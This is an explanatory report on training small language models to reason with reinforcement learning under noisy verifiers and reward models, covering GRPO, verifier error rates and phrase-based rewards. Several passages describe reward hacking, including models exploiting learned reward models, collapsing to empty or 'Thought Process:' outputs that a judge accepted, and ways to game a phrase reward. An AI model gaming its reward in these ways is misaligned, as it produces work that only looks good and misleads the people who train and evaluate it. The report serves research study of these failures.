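# Can small language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with noisy reward models?

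## What would it mean for a small model to learn reasoning from an imperfect reward?

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters it has, so a "3B" model has three billion. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The result is called a base model. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a score, can then turn a base model into one that works through a problem before answering. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether this still succeeds when the model is small and the score contains mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such mistakes, many of them on models small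 enough to train on a single server.

A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama base model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Some base models are much closer to answering than others. When Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several of them bare mathematics questions, the Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining text already contained questions joined to their answers. Two base models of equal size can therefore differ greatly in how readily they answer questions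 before reinforcement learning begins.

There is no official size limit for a "small" model. *A Short Survey on Small Reasoning Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets it at about 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which as of 2025 included most models below 10B. Nearly all the experiments on noisy rewards use models between 0.5B and 9B, and this report uses "small" to mean that range. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this kind of training famous in January 2025, has 671B parameters and needs a server with at least eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs) to run.

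### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own answers instead of copying worked solutions. Most of the studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each step, the training program takes a prompt, such as an algebra problem, and samples a group of complete answers, called rollouts, from the current model. The rollouts differ because sampling is random. A checker gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. From these rewards, the program computes each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group. It then updates the model's parameters so that tokens become more likely if their rollout had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one.

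For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, sampled 64 rollouts per question to train a 7B model; later studies often make do with eight. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A lucky guess at the end of muddled working therefore reinforces the muddle along with the guess.

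If only the first of four rollouts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. If the checker mistakenly accepts the second answer as well, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, and both the mean and the standard deviation become 0.5.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward without error | Advantage | Reward with one error | Advantage |
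|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 3 | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

The mistake reverses the sign of rollout 2's advantage, so the update now makes a wrong answer more likely. It also changes the advantages of the rollouts that the checker judged correctly. The right answer's advantage shrinks by about two-fifths, and rollouts 3 and 4 are penalized more heavily than before, although nothing about them has changed. The step is still of some use, because the right answer keeps a positive advantage and the advantages of the three wrong answers still sum to a negative number.

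Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO is based on, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. The critic is usually about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which avoids the memory and computation the critic would need.

### Verifiers, reward models and their mistakes

The reward can come from a verifier or a reward model. A verifier marks an answer right or wrong. The most common verifiers use hand-written rules to extract the final answer and compare it with a reference, or run tests on a program the model has written. A reward model is a trained network that scores an answer, and it usually learns to do so from people's choices between two answers. Language models that act as verifiers fall between the two. They take an answer and the reference as input and classify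 them as a match or a mismatch.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first training stage that used two rule-based rewards, one for format and one for accuracy. The final answer had to appear in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. The developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. This is usually called reward hacking, where the model drifts towards whatever earns a high score, whether or not the answer is any good.

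Rule-based verifiers also make errors, mostly false negatives, where they reject a correct answer. A checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that get no reward. Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong 32B model and found an average FNR of 14%. More than 99% of the answers those verifiers accepted were correct.

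*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, finding that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by one rule-based verifier were correct. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, whereas Huang and colleagues report the share of right answers that the rules rejected. If 80 of 100 answers are right and a verifier rejects 14% of those along with all 20 wrong answers, about 11 of its 31 rejections are mistaken, which is more than a third.

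In the worked example, a false negative on rollout 1 would leave all four rewards at 0. Every reward would then equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Xu and colleagues saw this on a large scale early in the training of 7B Qwen models on hard problems. The verifier found no correct rollout for half of the prompts, but a more careful check by other language models lowered that share to 35%.

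A false positive is the opposite error, a reward for a wrong answer, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that are rewarded. Coding tasks are a common example. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, so a wrong program can pass them all. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1B to 1.5B parameters on these exercises and compared the original tests with an extended set of about 105 per task. For one 1.5B model, Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests and confirmed real bugs in just under half. Many of the other disagreements came from problems with the tests themselves, so the extended set is also imperfect.

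Language models acting as verifiers tend to be more lenient than rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. The tendency is not universal, since a 7B reward model in their survey rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2% of wrong ones.

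Researchers often combine the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) into Youden's index (J = 1 − FPR − FNR), which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one no better than chance. A reward model's scores need other measures too, such as statistical calibration, which is how well the scores match the share of answers with those scores that turn out to be good. Reward noise is any difference between the reward a rollout gets and the reward a faultless judge would give. Many experiments inject random flips that average out over many steps, but the errors from Zhang's thin tests persist, because a wrong program that passes them once passes them every time.

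### What counts as reasoning

Researchers use "reasoning behaviour" to mean intermediate steps that help reach the answer, including steps that check or revise earlier ones. They measure it in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

The most common measure of reasoning is accuracy on problems outside the training set. A related measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues use pass@8 before training to see whether a model can find right answers at all, since reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if the model never samples one. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* Their 1.5B and 3B models solved none of a set of graph puzzles in 16 tries, so they had to use 7B and 8B models for that domain.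 Accuracy also depends on how the question is presented. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given the bare question and 0.0% when the same question was put in DeepSeek-R1's template. A rise from 0.0% might reflect little more than the model getting used to the template.

Answer length is the weakest of the measures, though it is easy to record and many early reports treated longer answers as a sign of deeper thought. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to ten base models from 0.5B to 32B. DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 while its accuracy more than doubled. Mistral-7B's answers also ran long, but many were mixed-language gibberish that continued to the length limit. Part of the growth can also come from GRPO itself. Liu and colleagues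 point out that its standard formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and wrong answers drift longer.

That leaves the behaviours themselves. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, set out four that later studies have borrowed or adapted:

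- verification, or checking a result ("Let's verify this result by...")
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that fails ("This approach won't work because...")
- subgoal setting, or splitting the problem into steps ("To solve this, we first need to...")
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the starting numbers

A second language model usually does the counting, and it can miss things. Gandhi and colleagues noticed this in a 3B Qwen model that they trained on a number puzzle. Early in training, the model wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another, without comment, until one worked. It was still checking, but it wrote fewer words that the second model could count as checks.

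In some models, accuracy and reasoning behaviours rise together. In the runs by Zeng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B roughly doubled its average score, from 10.6% to 22.0%, and verification and enumeration of cases became three to four times as frequent. Under the same recipe, Qwen2.5-7B went from 40.3% to 55.2% with hardly any change in these behaviours, which it had shown from the start. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million answers from Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B and 7B and Llama-3.1-8B for changes of approach in the middle of an answer, such as "wait, let's re-evaluate". Such shifts appeared in about 6% of answers, did not become more common with training, and seldom improved the answer, although accuracy on mathematics rose by 4 to 8 points over the same runs. Their detector recorded "no shift" in doubtful cases, so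 the true share may be somewhat higher. Prompting a model to reconsider at moments of high uncertainty did help, raising accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points.

Averages can also hide a real change. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning left the average answer length (7,148 tokens before, 7,136 after) and the overall amount of backtracking nearly unchanged, but more of the backtracking now occurred on problems the model could solve. A claim that a small model "learned to reason" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures changed.

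### Why the question matters, and two ways to read it

If reinforcement learning needed a clean reward, it would be limited to a few subjects, because perfect checkers are rare. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, go further and say that none exists in practice, though multiple-choice tests and contests with whole-number answers come close. Checkers are worse outside mathematics and code. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based verifier recognised fewer than 60% of right answers to general science questions, and in fields such as finance and law, developers already rely on language models that grade against a written rubric.

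Small models also matter because they cost less to train. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and Plesner and colleagues report that each of their runs, on models of 4B to 9B, took about 64 GPU-hours on the newer H100. A university group or a small company can pay for a run like that and repeat it with a different kind of noise, but few could do the same with a 671B model.

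"Can small models learn from noisy rewards?" can mean two things. The weaker question is whether the model improves at all, which researchers can test by comparing it before and after training. The stronger question is whether it performs as well as it would have after training on a clean reward. Testing that requires a second run with the same model, problems and number of steps, but with the most accurate reward the researchers can build. Both comparisons need a more reliable final measure than the training reward, which can overstate the model's ability. In Zhang's 1.5B runs, thin tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, with no matching gain on held-out tasks.

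The two readings can give different answers for the same experiment. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based verifier that rejected some correct answers, and the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0%. When they added a 1.5B language model to recheck rejected answers, the average reached 57.3%. On the weak reading, training with the imperfect verifier clearly succeeded. On the strong reading, it fell short by at least 2.3 points, and perhaps more, since the improved verifier also had faults.

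Training length also complicates the strong reading. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. If a noisy run trails the clean one at step 400, it may still reach the same accuracy later or it may have levelled off below it, and only a longer run can show which.

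## What happened when a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with noisy reward models?

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on two kinds of imperfect reward. One came from a mathematics checker whose verdicts they deliberately reversed, and the other from learned reward models that made their own errors. The 3B model coped well with the reversed verdicts, but under the learned reward models its responses shrank to a few tokens. It wrote out its reasoning again only when the researchers added a small bonus for phrases such as "first, I need to".

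### Mathematics with reversed rewards

The mathematics runs used PPO and 57,000 problems. For each problem, the model wrote four rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens, and a rule-based checker gave each boxed answer a reward of 1 or 0. Lv and colleagues then flipped the rewards for each problem with probability p, which they varied from 0% to 50%. A flip reversed the rewards of all four rollouts, so 1, 1, 1, 0 became 0, 0, 0, 1.

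Qwen2.5-7B began at about 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards. When rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, it peaked at 72.02%, and at lower flip rates it learned about as fast as in the clean run. At a 40% flip rate, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, so the updates still favour right answers. Training collapsed at 50% because both then receive an average of 0.5, and the reward carries no information about correctness.

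Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated a 40% flip rate and ended close to its result with clean rewards, though it took noticeably longer to get there. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three models, did worst. It trailed the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at a 30% flip rate. Parameter count therefore did not determine how well the models tolerated noise. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists base-model scores on MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500: 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, 42.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and 20.5% for Llama3-8B, the release before Llama 3.1. So the 3B model, though less than half the size of the Llama model, probably started with about twice its ability in mathematics.

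Those scores also change what the 5% start means. The model already solved half of MATH under its developers' own test conditions, so reinforcement learning did not produce all of its 72%. Much of the early rise probably comes from learning to finish answers and put them where the checker can read them. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* found starting scores that were far too low in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers it examined. The gap between the noisy and clean runs is safer to interpret, since both began from the same model and prompt. It is 3.8 points, or about 5% of the clean run's gain measured from 5% and about 15% measured from 49.8%. Even this comparison uses a benchmark that Qwen2.5 models may have seen in pretraining, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* warns.

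Accuracy fluctuated more on the other two tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2024 (competition math problems), and the run with 20% flips peaked higher than the clean run. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer raises the score by more than 3 points.

The noise in these runs was also less harmful than a real checker's errors would be. Accuracy levelled off within 150 steps of 128 questions each, or at most 19,200 questions, about a third of the training set. The model would therefore seldom have seen the same question twice, so it had little chance to learn a particular wrong verdict. Zhu and Kang (2026) similarly object in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which are deterministic. Whether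 the flips apply to whole questions or single outputs also matters. Lv and colleagues expected flips on single outputs to do little more than slow training, but Plesner and colleagues later found that in code generation, flips on whole questions did less harm than flips on single outputs.

Based on the flip experiment, Lv and colleagues suspect that many wrong answers contain sound reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. They also suspect that reinforcement learning mostly brings out ways of reasoning that the model acquired in pretraining. But the flip results don't require this explanation, because an average reward of 0.6 for right answers and 0.4 for wrong ones would make right answers more likely even if the wrong ones contained nothing useful. Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which they stopped checking answers altogether.

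### Rewarding phrases without checking answers

For this experiment, Lv and colleagues looked through the outputs of a model they had trained with clean rewards and picked out 40 frequent phrases that seemed to mark useful reasoning. Their reasoning pattern reward (RPR) gave a response 1/40 for each of these phrases it contained, up to a total of 1. Their published example code counts each phrase only once and subtracts a penalty for repeated runs of 20 words. A response with ten of the phrases and no such repetition scores 0.25 whether its answer is right or wrong.

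Some of the phrases match the behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues described, such as "let me check" for verification and "doesn't work" for backtracking. Much of the list consists of ordinary connectives, such as "therefore", "for example" and "because we", which appear in almost any explanation. One entry is a misspelling of "makes sense", so the model could rarely earn the reward for it.

With RPR as its only reward, Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, less than 6 points below the clean run. Qwen2.5-3B also peaked close to its clean run, and its highest AIME 2024 score came under RPR. These results probably depended on the reward being informative, because the 7B model collapsed when it was trained on the same problems with 50% of rewards flipped, which made the reward uninformative. Lv and colleagues infer that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to be encouraged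 to use it. They did not include a run that rewarded any boxed answer, right or wrong, which would have shown how much of the gain came from format alone.

The gain did not last. Later in training, the 7B model began to revisit finished work repeatedly until it hit the length limit without giving an answer. In one published example, it had already reached the correct option, "A", but kept reasoning. The repetition penalty did not prevent this because the model approached the problem differently each time and seldom repeated the same text. The phrase list may have encouraged the habit. It includes "try again", "not correct" and "not working", so a response that solves the problem on the first attempt can receive a lower reward than one that includes self-criticism.

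This decline weakens the 70.21% result, because that figure is a peak the researchers could locate only by using the right answers to the test problems. RPR would be most useful on tasks where answers are hard to check, and there a developer would have no obvious sign of when to stop training.

### Three reward models for open-ended requests

The second half of the study used HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset of 40,500 open-ended questions that have no single right answer. Each question comes with the preceding conversation and two responses that people have rated for helpfulness. Lv and colleagues took a Qwen2.5-7B model, added an output layer that produces a single score, and trained it to give 1 to the more helpful response of each pair and 0 to the less helpful one. These labels are somewhat crude, because when both responses are excellent, one still gets a 0. They saved copies of this reward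 model when it classified 65%, 75% and 85% of validation responses correctly.

The model was prompted to think about the request before writing its final response in a separate answer section. The reward model received only the answer section, so reasoning could increase the reward only by improving the answer.

After two models had each trained for 200 steps, GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, compared their responses to 200 held-out questions. It judged each pair twice, reversing the order the second time to cancel any preference for the response that came first. Three graduate students also judged the responses. They declared fewer ties but reached similar overall results. Lv and colleagues report the net win rate, which is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost.

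Qwen2.5-7B did about equally well with the two better reward models. The run with the 85% model had a net win rate of only 4 points over the run with the 75% model, compared with 25 points over the run with the 65% model.

Youden's index allows a rough comparison with the mathematics runs. Every HelpSteer3 pair has one response labelled 1 and one labelled 0, so the index equals twice the accuracy minus one. For the mathematics runs, it equals 1 − 2p if the checker made no other errors.

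| Task and model | Reward | J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | no flips | 1.0 | peak of 75.85% on MATH-500 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% flips | 0.2 | peak of 72.02% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 50% flips | 0 | collapse |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% flips | 0.4 | accuracy falls to 0 |
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 85%-accurate reward model | 0.7 | standard of comparison |
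| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 75%-accurate reward model | 0.5 | 4 points behind |
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 65%-accurate reward model | 0.3 | 25 points behind |

The 7B model lost little in mathematics at J = 0.2 but a good deal on open-ended requests at J = 0.3. The contrast can't be quantified because one result is an accuracy and the other a net win rate, but it suggests that a reward model's mistakes do more damage than an equal amount of random error. One likely reason is that a reward model's errors depend on features of the response, which the model being trained can learn. Lv and colleagues also point to the spread of the scores. The variance was 0.1937 for the 85%-accurate reward model, 0.1161 for the 75% model and 0.0672 for the 65% model, whose scores clustered near 0.5 even when they fell on the correct side. They could not separate the effect of low spread from that of low accuracy.

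The small differences in these results deserve little weight. With 200 questions and no ties, the 95% margin of error on a net win rate is about 14 points either way, and ties narrow it only somewhat. A 25-point lead is well outside that margin, but a 4-point lead is compatible with no difference or with one large enough to matter. It is therefore uncertain whether a 75%-accurate reward model is nearly as good as an 85%-accurate one, although the 3B runs described below gave a similar gap of 5 points.

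### The 3B model stops reasoning

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with the same kind of reward, its responses grew longer at first and then shrank rapidly to just a few tokens, unlike those of the 7B model. Lv and colleagues note that the same rise and fall occurred in TinyZero, an earlier open-source project, when a model's task was beyond its initial abilities. They add that the cause remains poorly understood.

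One possibility is that reasoning did not increase the model's reward. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes such a "reasoning collapse" in models that label texts on subjective questions. The model improved faster when it guessed the label directly than when it reasoned first. Training therefore penalized long responses, and their length fell sharply after about 70 steps. GRPO and related algorithms did not solve the problem for the Qwen model, though Mistral-7B gained consistently from reasoning on the same tasks. Training would likewise push a 3B model to stop reasoning if reasoning seldom improved its answers.

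That account explains the lost reasoning better than the lost answers. A few tokens can fully answer a labelling task, but not a request for a lesson plan. Perhaps the reward model scored nearly empty answers too high. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged mathematics answers and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs that the judge accepted. If the HelpSteer3 reward model gave a nearly empty answer 0.4, for example, while the 3B model's real attempts averaged 0.35, training would favour nearly empty answers.

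The published results do not settle which explanation is right. Lv and colleagues plot the length of the 3B model's responses but not their scores, and the reward model's accuracy figures are based on HelpSteer3's own responses, not those of a 3B model in the middle of training. The set-up may have made a collapse more likely. The open-ended runs largely kept the settings of the mathematics runs, which left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so nothing pulled the model back once its responses began to shrink.

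### The repair, step by step

To counter the collapse, Lv and colleagues combined the reward models with RPR. They call this calibrating the reward model, though the method does not calibrate it in the statistical sense of making its scores agree with frequencies. The procedure for each rollout is as follows.

1. The model writes its reasoning and then its answer, in separate sections.
2. The reward model scores the answer. Call the score s.
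3. If s is at least 0.5, the reward is s, and the phrases play no part.
4. If s is below 0.5, the program computes the RPR from the reasoning section alone, multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to s.

In symbols, with a threshold τ = 0.5 and a weight α = 0.1,

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \ge \tau \\ s + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{RPR} & \text{if } s < \tau \end{cases}$$

Suppose the reward model scores an answer 0.42 and the reasoning before it contains 10 of the 40 phrases, with no repetition. The RPR is 10/40 = 0.25, the bonus is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the reward rises to 0.445. An otherwise identical rollout with no reasoning stays at 0.42. The bonus cannot exceed 0.1 and takes almost no compute.

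The bonus is small, but it changes the 3B model's incentives because it rewards reasoning directly. If the reward model rates most answers below 0.5, as it may well do for a weak model, nearly every rollout is eligible for the bonus. An almost empty response doesn't receive it because it contains none of the rewarded phrases. When two answers have nearly the same score, a bonus of a few hundredths can determine which one the update favours.

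The bonus is meant for false negatives, which are answers that scored low but deserved better. The method cannot tell these from answers that deserve a low score, so it gives true negatives the bonus too. Lv and colleagues accept this, arguing that a poor answer may follow from reasoning worth keeping. Their mathematics results give that argument some support, but only until the RPR-only run began to decline.

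The hard threshold can reverse the reward model's ranking of two answers, a side effect the paper does not discuss. If two rollouts with 16 phrases each score 0.49 and 0.51, only the lower-scoring one receives a bonus of 0.04, which raises it to 0.53 and puts it ahead of the other. Such reversals can happen only near the threshold, but the 65% reward model's scores cluster there.

The method does not correct false positives, so a bad answer that the reward model scores at 0.8 keeps that reward. Lv and colleagues considered discounting high-scoring responses that lack the phrases, but decided against it because a heavy discount could bring back the overthinking they had seen in mathematics. They leave this as an open problem. For a small model, false positives may be more serious than false negatives, since generous scores for empty answers may have caused the collapse.

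*Noise-corrected GRPO*, from later the same year (2025), deals with both kinds of error: right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right. It treats the reward as a correct verdict that may have been randomly flipped, and adjusts the training signal for the flip rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, it gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with real reward models. Unlike RPR, it needed a labelled sample of answers to estimate the rates, and it assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

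### What the bonus did for each model

The 7B results are better documented. The run with the 65% reward model trailed the run with the 85% model by 25 points without the bonus and by 8 with it. The bonus also improved the run with the 85% model, and Lv and colleagues report a maximum gain of 30 points over an unmodified reward model. Adding the bonus slightly reduced the variance of the scores, from 0.1937 to 0.1889 for the 85% model and from 0.0672 to 0.0653 for the 65% model, so a wider spread of scores cannot explain the gains.

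Given the size of the test, the remaining 8-point gap could be zero or close to 20 points. The drop from 25 points is more believable because GPT-4o and the human judges agreed that the gap shrank. Both were told to value informative, thorough answers, so some of the gain may come from added detail. The published samples are consistent with this explanation. When asked how to build a chatbot, the 7B model trained with the unmodified 85% reward model wrote a program with a single test case, while the version trained with the bonus wrote fuller comments and a more complete interactive loop.

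With the bonus, Qwen2.5-3B no longer collapsed, and its responses stayed long instead of shrinking to almost nothing. Lv and colleagues report this for reward models of about 75% accuracy and above, so they have not shown that the bonus prevents collapse in a 3B model trained with the noisiest of the three reward models. When both runs used the bonus, the model trained with the 85% reward model had a net win rate of 5 points over the one trained with the 75% reward model.

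### Does the bonus lower what a model needs from pretraining?

Lv and colleagues conclude that phrase rewards lower the requirements for pretrained models, "enabling less capable models to exhibit reasoning behavior". Their evidence for the 3B model is mainly the length of its responses and two sample outputs, which they call imperfect. In one sample, the model plans a slide presentation that teaches primary-school pupils about statistical charts, and carries out the plan. In the other, it works through a physics problem at the end of a long conversation. The samples show that the trained model can reason through a request, but not how often it does so or whether it could do so before training.

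Longer responses are especially weak evidence that the method works. The bonus rewards phrases in the reasoning section, and a longer section has room for more of them, so responses should lengthen whether or not the answers improve. Lv and colleagues also chose α for its effect on length. They first tried α = 1 and saw response lengths much like those under the unmodified reward model. They then tried smaller values and adopted 0.1 because it made responses much longer, so the added length is hardly independent confirmation of the method.

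The direction of that effect is also strange. With α = 1, the answer's score in the worked example would rise from 0.42 to 0.67 rather than to 0.445, a far stronger incentive to write the phrases. One would expect the larger bonus to lengthen responses more, but it hardly lengthened them at all. Lv and colleagues don't explain this, and until someone does, it is doubtful that the bonus works the way they describe.

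The 5-point comparison does not fill the gap, because both models in it had the bonus. A comparison between the rescued 3B model and the same model before training is still missing. It would show whether training improved the model at all, which is the weaker of the two readings of this report's question. Beating the collapsed run shows little, because almost anything that kept the answers from vanishing would do so. A plain length bonus, without the phrase list, might have been enough. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* proposes a length constraint as its remedy for collapse. Comparing that constraint with RPR on the same 3B model would show whether the phrases themselves contribute anything.

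There are better ways to test whether written reasoning contributes to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) has a second model predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. If the reasoning leads to the answer, the second model should reach the same one. Open-ended requests would need a looser test, perhaps checking whether the final response follows the plan in the reasoning section. The lesson-plan sample would pass, but it is a single example chosen for display, so it doesn't show how often other responses would.

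The phrase "less capable" also needs care, because Qwen2.5-3B is small but its base version scored 42.6% on MATH, and it had already tolerated 40% flips. To show that RPR lowers what a model needs from pretraining, the researchers would have to rescue a model that pretraining left weak. Llama-3.1-8B was the obvious candidate, but they left it out of the open-ended task because they judged its basic abilities too limited for effective training.

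Later work casts doubt on that judgement. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to write long reasoning before answering open-ended requests, using a reward model based on human preferences. Across 40 runs, this beat standard training with the same kind of reward model. After training on only 7,000 prompts, the Llama base model outperformed Meta's instruction-tuned version, which was trained in several stages on more than 25 million examples. So a model that failed badly when rewards were randomly flipped in mathematics can still learn to reason usefully from an imperfect reward model. The experiments did not include models smaller than 7B, so they don't explain why the 3B model collapsed.

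### Later tests of phrase rewards

The study is still a first-version preprint from May 2025, and nobody appears to have replicated its use of RPR to rescue the 3B model. In their survey of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi include the flip experiments but mention no replication of RPR. Other work has included related rewards, with mixed implications.

The most favourable result comes from *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used an automated search to try 50 reward functions over several rounds. The best one rewarded reasoning spread over several lines, without checking the answer, and reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.787. The top three all rewarded the structure of the reasoning and averaged 0.785, against 0.695 for the two rewards in the top ten that checked only the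 outcome. This comparison covers only five rewards, and the researchers call it no more than suggestive. They also found that harsh penalties with no check on correctness could overwhelm training before the model had produced anything worth rewarding.

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) limits the influence of phrase rewards when training models to answer questions about sound. It gives a keyword reward a weight of 1, against 5 for a correct answer, and adds a separate penalty for overthinking. This design guards against the decline that Lv and colleagues saw in mathematics, but it requires checkable answers, which HelpSteer3 does not have.

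A case from Gupta and Joshi shows the risk of relying on phrases most clearly. The judge was a language model that tended to accept any response that opened like a piece of reasoning, and by the end of training, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". RPR is harder to exploit because one phrase earns only a fortieth of the full reward. But a short paragraph that contained every phrase once would earn nearly all of it without triggering the repetition penalty. Under the combined reward, the same paragraph would add at most 0.1, and only to an answer that had scored below 0.5.

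## How much random error can the reward contain before learning stops?

In Lv and colleagues' mathematics runs, the limit for Qwen2.5-7B was between 40% and 50% flipped rewards. This limit is a special case of a rule for random errors that also covers verifiers that misjudge right and wrong answers at different rates. Experiments have given different results for how much a model learns below the limit, partly because the errors followed different patterns.

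### Where the limit comes from

Take a single prompt, and let p be the chance that a rollout from the current model is wrong. A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong answer earns it with probability FPR. The difference between the two is

$$J = (1 - \mathrm{FNR}) - \mathrm{FPR} = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

This is Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests.

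In a large group, the mean reward is

$$q = (1-p)(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

and since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the same mean from every reward, which leaves the difference between right and wrong answers at J, and then divides by σ. The gap in expected advantage is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

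Suppose the model solves a problem half the time and the verifier misjudges 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then J is 0.6 and σ is 0.5. Right answers get an average advantage of +0.6 and wrong ones −0.6, a gap of 1.2. A perfect verifier would give +1 and −1, a gap of 2.

The gap J stays positive whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1, so a verifier can make many errors of one kind if it makes few of the other. One that rejects 70% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one has J = 0.3. Accuracy is a bad substitute for J. If 90% of the rollouts are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, yet its J is 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

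### Learning, drift and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to work out how p changes over a training run. They reduce the model to a choice between a right and a wrong answer, controlled by one adjustable number called a logit. The average update to the logit is proportional to the gap times p(1 − p), because the comparison needs both right and wrong rollouts. A change in the logit then changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly responds. Together these give

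$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where t is the number of training steps and η is the learning rate. Since η, σ and the squared terms are all positive, the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns.
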